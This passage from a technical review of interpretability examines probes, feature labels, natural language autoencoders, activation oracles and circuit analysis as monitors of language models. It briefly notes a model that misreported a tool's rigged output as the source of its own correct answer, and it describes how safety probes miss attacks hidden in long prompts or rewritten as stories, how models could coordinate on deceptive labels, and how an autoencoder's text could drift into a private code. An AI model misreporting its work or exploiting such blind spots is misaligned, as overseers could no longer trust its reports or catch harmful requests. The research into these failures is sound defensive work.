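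If the activations encode t and g equally strongly, in separate directions, the smallest weights that keep the training scores the same give 2t + 2g − 2. This probe puts the probability of toxicity at 50% both for abuse that names nobody and for a harmless question about a group. If the activations encode g three times as strongly as t, the smallest weights give 0.4t + 3.6g − 2, and the probabilities become 17% for the abuse and 83% for the harmless question. The probe would still have a perfect test score and be labelled "toxicity". Labelled examples of the two missing kinds of request would expose the problem, and training on them could correct it.

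*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem in a trained model. The system prompt states a secret bit, and the model is rewarded for reporting it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same with allies, so a truth probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. When these probes were tested on conversations with rivals, where the two are opposites, their average AUROC at the last layer of Gemma 2 9B was 0.006, meaning they ranked almost every pair of examples the wrong way round.

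Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so this result does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth. Their training set was about twice as large, which may explain some of the gain, and since the prompt states the bit, they may only have read a copy of it. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes with perfect accuracy on held-out allies had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of conversations with rivals, so the original validation was a poor guide to how a probe would perform on rivals.

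Probes for harmful requests can fail in the same way on standard datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on published collections of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections, but those for Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 8–42% of the requests in two other collections of harmful requests.

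The researchers tested what the probes had learned by removing the harmful content from requests but keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For one collection, a probe on the same Llama model wrongly flagged 79% of these harmless versions. After the researchers rephrased them, it flagged only 4%. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases had done almost as well as the probes on the original collections.

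The model may represent harm despite these failures. The training data contained few harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, so a probe could succeed on it without learning to tell the two apart.

### When a correlate is enough

A probe may be useful for monitoring even if it detects only something that accompanies the concept. If a certain phrasing reliably accompanies harmful requests, a probe that detects the phrasing can flag them for a closer look. Barez and colleagues defend probes on the grounds that a safety filter has to detect danger but doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind it. Probes also add little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more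 computation. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

This defence holds as long as the probe's score has the same relationship to harm in use as it had in testing. The test data must therefore resemble the inputs the monitor will receive, including harmless ones that look harmful. The relationship can change if the inputs change, if developers update the model, or if users learn to avoid the cue the probe relies on.

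Google DeepMind met the first of these problems while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which it has since deployed in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that a standard linear probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts. The probe averages its score over all n tokens:

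score = (1/n) × (w · h₁ + … + w · hₙ)

Suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 9 points more per token than ordinary text. It raises the average score by 0.9 points in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.001 points in a prompt of 900,000.

A different probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Although it was trained without long prompts, it missed only 3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. However, it missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to a language model gave a lower overall error rate than using the probe or the language model alone.

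A probe can perform poorly on new data even when that data looks similar to its training data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard probe trained on one collection of maths problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another, with the model unchanged.

Updating the model can also make a probe unreliable. Duan trained probes on two open models, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were affected most and probes for refusal least. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present but encoded differently.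 Realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 of the failures chosen for this test, without any new labels.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, because it doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) used a probe to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's results. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts.

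Checking an agent repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with ten checks has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of triggering at least one. Developers need enough harmless cases to set a strict threshold. If they set it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the probability that more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it can be as high as 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% only when m is at least 59.

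Developers often hope that activations will reveal something about a model's behaviour that the transcript doesn't. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with monitors more flexible than linear probes. The monitors predicted whether a user's hint or a hidden instruction had changed a model's answer. Some read the activations from the original run, while others read activations from a replay with paraphrased text, different formatting or an added system prompt. Access to the original run improved the AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best replay. The benefit was larger when paraphrasing the input changed the model's behaviour.

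## Describing features and activations in words

A probe scores a concept that somebody chose in advance, but other tools can describe a model's internal state in words without being given a concept. Some label the features of an SAE one at a time, and others write a paragraph about a whole activation. In both cases the description is a proposed τ, and it can be wrong even when it reads well.

### How a feature gets its label

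An SAE for a language model typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe the usual procedure for naming them:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and save the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, called the explainer, and ask what they have in common. If the feature responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label might be "mathematics". If it responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label might be "spelling mistakes".
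3. Give the label and some new passages to another language model, called the scorer, which has to predict from the label where the feature will be active.

People can do this work too, but studies that rely on them typically inspect only about a hundred features. The AI company OpenAI automated the procedure in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes three ways to score a label:

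- Simulation: the scorer predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.
- Detection: the scorer decides whether a passage contains anything that fits the label.
- Fuzzing: the passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

For example, suppose a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 5 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 8 and 2. The correlation is 0.97. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, so it is below 1 only because the scorer predicted some activation on the last token, where there was none.

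### What triggers a feature and what it does

All three scores test labels that describe what triggers a feature. Researchers can also label a feature by its effect on the output, such as by listing the tokens it makes more likely or by steering with it and describing what changes. The label "say Austin", in the attribution graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas, describes a feature by its effect.

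A label for what activates a feature can be quite different from a label for what the feature does to the output. In the refusing model, a feature might be active on insults and raise the probability of "I can't help with that". An auditor who knows only the trigger would label it "insults" and might not realise that it affects refusals, while the label "refusal", based only on the effect, would leave out what activates the feature.

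Chen's survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every label as a hypothesis and separates three claims about a sentiment feature, each of which needs its own test. The feature may predict a text's sentiment, it may change the output's sentiment when researchers steer with it, or the model may use it in its own decision about sentiment. A good simulation score supports only the first claim, and the survey cites a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues in which a label could score well yet miss what the unit does in the model.

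### When labels mislead

In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. According to Chen's summary, the explanation of a feature depends on which data researchers search for its top activations. Suppose a feature responds to the names of demographic groups. An engineer who searches a collection of abusive posts will find that the top passages are all abusive, and will probably label the feature "abuse". A search of encyclopedia articles would suggest a different label.

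In *DECODE*, Kim and colleagues sort the failures by source. Sometimes the explainer is at fault because it misses a shared spelling pattern, topic or tone. In other cases the SAE is at fault, as a feature may be active on texts with nothing in common, or two features may split one concept between them arbitrarily. A low score doesn't show which of these happened.

A label may not score low even when features split a concept arbitrarily. If two features each respond to a random half of mathematical terms, "mathematics" looks like a good label for both, but an engineer who ablates one to remove the concept will leave half of it in place. Researchers have also found features that seem to follow a concept but don't activate on some arbitrary exceptions, where another feature activates instead.

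A scorer can do well without reading the label. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The pipeline cuts 17-token passages around the token where the feature is most active, and that token is the ninth in 91% of the positive examples. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and accepts a passage whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative examples, was 0.979. The language models that read the labels scored 0.838.

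Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. The rule's exact score depends on that reconstruction, and it falls to 0.880 when the marks in the negative examples are placed randomly. Another rule only counts the marks, so it doesn't depend on their positions. It scored 0.969.

The test is flawed, but the labels may still be informative. In the few examples where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also cut passages at random points, which removes the clue, and ran the simulation test on 49 features. One scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. Labels therefore help to predict where a feature is active, although this correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the score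 of the best rule that ignores the label.

Even a score that depends on the label may reveal little about the model. Chen cites Heap and colleagues (2026), who found that SAEs for transformers with random weights scored well on standard metrics. Some heat maps failed the randomisation test in the same way. Using language models both to write the labels and to check them is also risky. Kim and colleagues point to evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels.

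### A test of "where" and "what" with people

Tests with human participants can have the same weakness. In an established test for vision models, people see examples of images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another. They could evidently rule out an answer by using the weakly activating examples to work out what the feature was not.

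Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks. In both, a participant studies a feature through a synthetic image and nine photographs that activate it strongly, along with heat maps showing where in each photograph the feature is active. For the "where" task, the participant clicks where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click on a spot of average activation scores 50, and one on the peak scores 100. For the "what" task, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 5.

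The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between the description and the parts of the photographs where the feature is most active, as measured by a separate model that compares text with images. Descriptions of unrelated features score 0.19 on average. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

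The study tested SAE features from six vision transformers. For each of 559 photographs, it used the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives the median scores and the average confidence.

| Model | Trained on | Where | What: plausibility | What: agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
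| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for "where" and for agreement. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to how well they understood a model's features, as in the earlier heat-map experiments.

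Across the six models, the "where" score correlates strongly with plausibility (r = 0.84) and with agreement (r = 0.82). Both kinds of score are higher for models whose features are active in small, compact regions of the image. Colin and colleagues conclude that both tasks measure one stable property of a model's features, and that either task may be enough in future studies. These results are the best evidence against treating "where" and "what" as separate.

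But the correlation is calculated from six pairs of medians, and medians can move together even if the scores of individual features do not. Suppose one model has two features that score 9 and 7 for "where" and 7 and 9 for "what", and another has two that score 3 and 1 for "where" and 1 and 3 for "what". The "where" and "what" medians are both 8 for the first model and both 2 for the second, so they match perfectly, even though within each model the feature that is easier to locate is harder to describe. Colin and colleagues show real examples of features that people could locate but not describe, and of the reverse, but they don't report a correlation across individual features.

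"Where" in this study also means a place in an image, not the part of the model responsible for a behaviour. The researchers had partly localised the behaviour beforehand by picking the features that mattered most to each prediction. To click on the right part of a new photograph, a person needs some idea of what the feature responds to, even if they can't put it into words. Pointing is therefore much like the simulation test for labels, and it would be surprising if the two tasks were unrelated. The study shows that someone can understand a feature well enough to predict it and still be unable to name it, but it provides little evidence about whether finding the component behind a refusal also reveals what the component represents.

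### How a natural language autoencoder works

Labels describe features one at a time, and an activation may contain many. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the whole activation in a few sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. It has the same structure as an SAE, except that English text takes the place of the list of feature values:

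1. The researchers take an activation h from one layer of the model they want to study, the target model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives a prompt that asks for a description of the activation. The activation itself goes into the prompt in the place where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a text z of four or five short passages.
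3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer where h came from, reads only the text and produces an estimate R(z) of the activation.

Training minimises the average of ‖h − R(z)‖². To report the quality of the reconstruction, the researchers compare this error with the error of always guessing the average activation h̄:

share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

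If the average error is 0.2 with the text and 0.8 with the constant guess, for example, the text explains 75% of the variance.

Untrained copies of the model produce nonsense, because they have never received an activation in place of a token. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually brings the share of variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't see any activations, so its summaries are guesses about which features another model uses. The researchers accept that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

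After the warm start, the two parts train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is sampled words and the gradient doesn't pass through them. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style of the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models ended up explaining 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

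This objective does not require the text to make sense to a person. The verbaliser's text could become a private code that only the reconstructor can decode, and in some early runs without the warm start the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. Short summaries and rewrites that removed contradictions made the reconstruction worse than these changes did, but they also removed information.

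### False details and reliable themes

NLA descriptions are readable, but many of their details are false. They often include claims about the passage the target model was processing, and anyone can check these against the passage. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included the name of a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that didn't appear in the passage. Researchers call such invented details confabulations.

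Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from the text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, similarly recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and looking for confirmation by other methods.

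*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. In one example, the source gives a performer's stage name and then his real name. The NLA's description gets the theme right, referring to somebody's "actual full name", but offers several different names, all of them wrong.

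The same descriptions contain a lot of correct information. A language model that saw only the description could pick the real continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim that the source text doesn't support may also be true of the activation, since a passage about Korean history could well lead the model to represent a famous chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Lek and colleagues say they measured whether the text supported the claims, not whether the claims were accurate about the model's computation.

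The evidence is mixed on whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat, but Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and saw the rate rise as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The word "horizontal" rules out half of these possibilities, but right and left average to zero, just as all four do. The reconstructor's best guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful word. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps to remove the noise. It kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

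Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well reconstruction separates true descriptions from false ones. He used the reconstructor of one released NLA and scored a description as better if its reconstruction was closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description scored better than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent versions of itself with one claim changed to something false, it scored better in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is not reliably better than guessing. The sample is small and covers a single NLA, but an auditor is more likely to face the second, harder task, because they know which conversation an activation came from and need to know whether a particular sentence about it is true.

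### Editing the description to steer the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

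The researchers rewrote the description z as z′, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the steering strength. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat".

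Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the steering might just make that word more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit named no number. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. However, the setting is fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

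### Activation oracles

Unlike an NLA, which writes a description without being asked a specific question, an activation oracle answers the user's questions. The idea comes from *LatentQA*, which trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended it with more varied training data. Its oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations.

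The user's question contains placeholder tokens, and the oracle receives the activations at those positions. If vᵢ is an activation from the target model and hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder i, the oracle continues from

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖.

The scaling gives every inserted activation the same length as the one it joins, so the oracle can read activations from different layers.

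Oracles can recover some information that is not in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods, then gave them a prompt that contained only a person's name. An oracle that read the activations gave correct answers to open-ended questions about the person roughly 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without oracle training, the open models answered correctly roughly 5% of the time.

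The answers are hard to rely on. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that pressing an oracle for specifics produced made-up details, stated confidently. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation called text inversion, in which the oracle infers the nearby text from the activation, then answers as any reader of that text could.

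Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced both vague and invented answers by using better training questions and activations from several layers. They also found a way to discard weak answers with little compute. They tested it on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked the oracle ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight responses agreed, they kept answers in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those were correct.

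Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer unprompted descriptions as evidence, because a question gives the oracle a cue. If an auditor asks whether the refusing model is reacting to the name of a group, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. It is stronger evidence if an NLA mentions the group without being asked. However, an NLA may never mention the property an auditor cares about. It also generates up to 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript could take 5 million tokens. Anthropic has still found NLAs useful for generating hypotheses in its investigations of evaluation awareness, hidden objectives and unexpected changes of language.

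### Whether the description explains the output

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test, because a description can identify an activation, in the sense of picking it out from others, without establishing what it represents. In their example, one part of a description lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other part claims that the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, the claim about bad news could be removed or replaced with a false story about the model's purpose, and the reconstruction score would hardly change.

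The deletion experiments covered only claims about the text, so they don't settle the matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the results may not extend to claims about the model's thinking. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise distinguishes whether a claim about an activation is true from whether it describes the computation that follows.

Steering is a better test, because it can fail. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment with even numbers shows a causal connection between the activation and the answer. But they question the word "belief", because a representation of the instructions, or a plain tendency to give even numbers, could respond to the same steering in the same way. They propose listing claims about what an activation does separately from claims that only pick it out, and marking claims about what it does as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.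 This is reasonable where a test exists, but they point out that nobody has a known answer to check against for a hidden goal in a deployed model.

An auditor could apply the test to the refusing model. If an NLA describes the activation before a refusal as "hateful request about a group", the auditor can remove the hatred from one copy of the description and the group from another, then steer with each. If only removing the group stops the refusals, the group's name is the likelier cause. This comparison works only if the reconstructor changes just the edited concept each time, which the auditor would have to check.

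Even a successful test doesn't show how the model reached its output. An NLA reads only one layer, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which words in its description. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, as if the tool had produced it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was using that answer. An attribution graph showed how the answer reached the reply. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and when it wrote its reply, it attended more strongly to this early answer than to the tool's result.

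Whether a test succeeds can also depend on the choice of layer. In the rhyming experiment, the researchers replaced the activation at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the model's planning, it consistently produced "mouse".

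## Why neither answer settles the other

An auditor who has located the parts of a model behind a behaviour can find that more than one interpretation fits them. A convincing interpretation can also fit more than one place in the model. Researchers have found both problems in networks small enough to check the possibilities one by one, and there are signs of the same problems in language models.

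### Two orders of work

In the approach that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", researchers first search for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts compute. The study of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small followed this order. A circuit passes the test if it gives the same outputs as the whole network, and an interpretation passes if its values remain consistent with the network's computation.

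The opposite order, "what-then-where", begins with a candidate algorithm. Researchers then search the network for activations that play the role of the algorithm's variables. They have to think of the candidates themselves, because nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network plays the role of a particular variable. MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, illustrates it with the sum 17 + 25. In the method taught at school, the ones digits add up to 12, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 1 to the tens column. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry. The test makes the same change to the algorithm and to the network:

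1. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25, but set the carry to 0, its value for 30 + 47. The answer changes from 42 to 32.
2. Run the network on 17 + 25, but give the part that supposedly holds the carry the activation it has for 30 + 47.
3. Check whether the network also answers 32.

This is ordinary patching, except that the algorithm predicts exactly which wrong answer should appear. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Here are four pairs for an imaginary network:

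| Base sum | Carry taken from | Algorithm | Network | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 32 | 32 | Yes |
| 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 | 87 | 77 | No |
| 17 + 25 | 18 + 36 | 42 | 42 | Yes |
| 30 + 47 | 21 + 14 | 77 | 77 | Yes |

The accuracy is 3/4, or 0.75, which is only 0.25 higher than the score from patching a part that does nothing. That patch would leave the answers at 42 and 77 and score 0.5.

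A variable may be spread across many neurons, so swapping whole neurons can miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a direction v, of length 1, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v

Gradient descent adjusts v until the network's answers match the algorithm's on as many training pairs as possible. If one direction isn't enough to represent a variable, DAS learns several perpendicular directions.

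### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux and colleagues tried both orders on networks that compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

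There are so many possible interpretations partly because someone has to decide when a neuron counts as "on". Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only B is 1, 0.6 when only A is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.2 the neuron computes "A or B", with 0.5 it copies A, and with 0.8 it computes "A and B". The later neurons must fit the chosen reading, but many combinations remain.

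Even with the cut-off fixed, a gate can be ambiguous, because some combinations of its inputs never occur. In another of the study's networks, two neurons computed "not both" and "neither", and a later neuron could be read either as the OR of the two or as a copy of the "not both" neuron. Whenever "neither" is true, "not both" is also true, so the two readings always give the same output.

For the opposite order, the researchers started with two algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks whether both are true. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks whether either is true. The researchers then searched the groups of neurons for places where the intermediate steps fitted with an interchange accuracy of 1. They found 159 such placements, including some for each algorithm, so the test could not show which algorithm the network uses or where.

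Some of the explanations differ very little. In the other network, four of the 56 possible formulas for XOR fitted, and two of these are the same calculation with "on" and "off" swapped in the intermediate neurons. But the two algorithms in the main example have different intermediate steps, so near-duplicates are not the only reason that more than one explanation fits.

The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true numbers of circuit readings are higher because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

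Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model has to learn an enormous number of tasks, which might reduce the number of rival explanations. But it is also vastly larger than these networks, which might increase the number, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

Toy networks may also exaggerate the problem, because with only four possible combinations of 0 and 1 as inputs, a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why. GPT-2 small gives some reason to doubt that it will, since its backup heads take over when the main ones are disabled.

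### Searching for known variables in language models

MIB's second track is meant to compare methods for finding a variable that researchers have already named, which is possible even though nobody can list every explanation of a language model. The benchmark supplies an algorithm and pairs of inputs, and each method selects part of an activation. Most tasks are scored by interchange accuracy.

DAS uses the algorithm to learn new directions. Other methods learn which units to swap from a fixed set. The units can be ordinary dimensions (single neurons), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE features. As a baseline, MIB also swaps the whole activation. The table shows the percentage accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

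| Method | Position of the right answer, multiple choice, Gemma 2 2B | Position of the right answer, easy science, Llama 3.1 8B | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | Carry in addition, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 74 (84) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Ordinary dimensions | 56 (76) | 69 (82) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 72 (83) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) |
| SAE features | 48 (57) | 55 (67) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
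| Whole activation | 43 (69) | 47 (72) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

DAS had the best average on most tasks, which is unsurprising because it trains its directions on the measure that the benchmark scores. But it wasn't always ahead at the best layer. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, for example, it reached 96% for the position of the right answer, while ordinary dimensions and principal components both reached 100%. SAE features generally did no better than ordinary dimensions and often did worse, so an SAE's dictionary is not necessarily a good place to look for a variable that researchers can already name.

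The choice of input pairs matters as much as the choice of method. A model answering a multiple-choice question might represent the right answer's position ("the fourth option") or its letter ("D"). If position and letter always change together between the two inputs, transferring either one gives the same result. MIB therefore includes pairs whose inputs also label their options with different letters, so transferring the position should produce a different answer from transferring the letter.

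No method found convincing evidence of a carry. Scores for Gemma 2 were at chance, and those for Llama 3.1 were only slightly better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry at all, or may store it in a form that these methods cannot find. A low score is consistent with either explanation.

### A patch that opens its own route

High scores can also be misleading, because DAS looks for directions that produce the right output when patched, whether or not the model normally uses them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that has three hidden values. An input x produces the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the middle value plus the last one. The middle value could affect the output, but it is always 0, so the output always equals x and comes from the last value alone. The first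 value has no connection to the output.

Suppose x is 1 and the patch comes from a run where x is 5. Replacing the last value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two values instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction combines the first two values, so the difference in the first also changes the middle one. The patch therefore produces the expected output through the middle value, a route the network never uses on real inputs.

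The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search an MLP layer for the signal that encodes which name came first. Earlier work had found this layer unimportant for the task. Patching along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

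Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across neurons, and they object that a genuine direction can fail the check. In the toy network, they apply the check to the last hidden value, which does carry the signal. Without the part that cannot affect the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

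This result depends on leaving the direction shorter after part of it is removed. The code used by Makelov and colleagues instead rescales it to length 1, which returns the output to 5. The same happens for the suspect direction, so the check cannot tell the two apart in this network. The toy example shows that a misleading patch is possible, but it doesn't show that the check can detect one.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas their own work on another model reached an interchange accuracy of about 85%. They conclude that the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this signal, so a single component that removes almost half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

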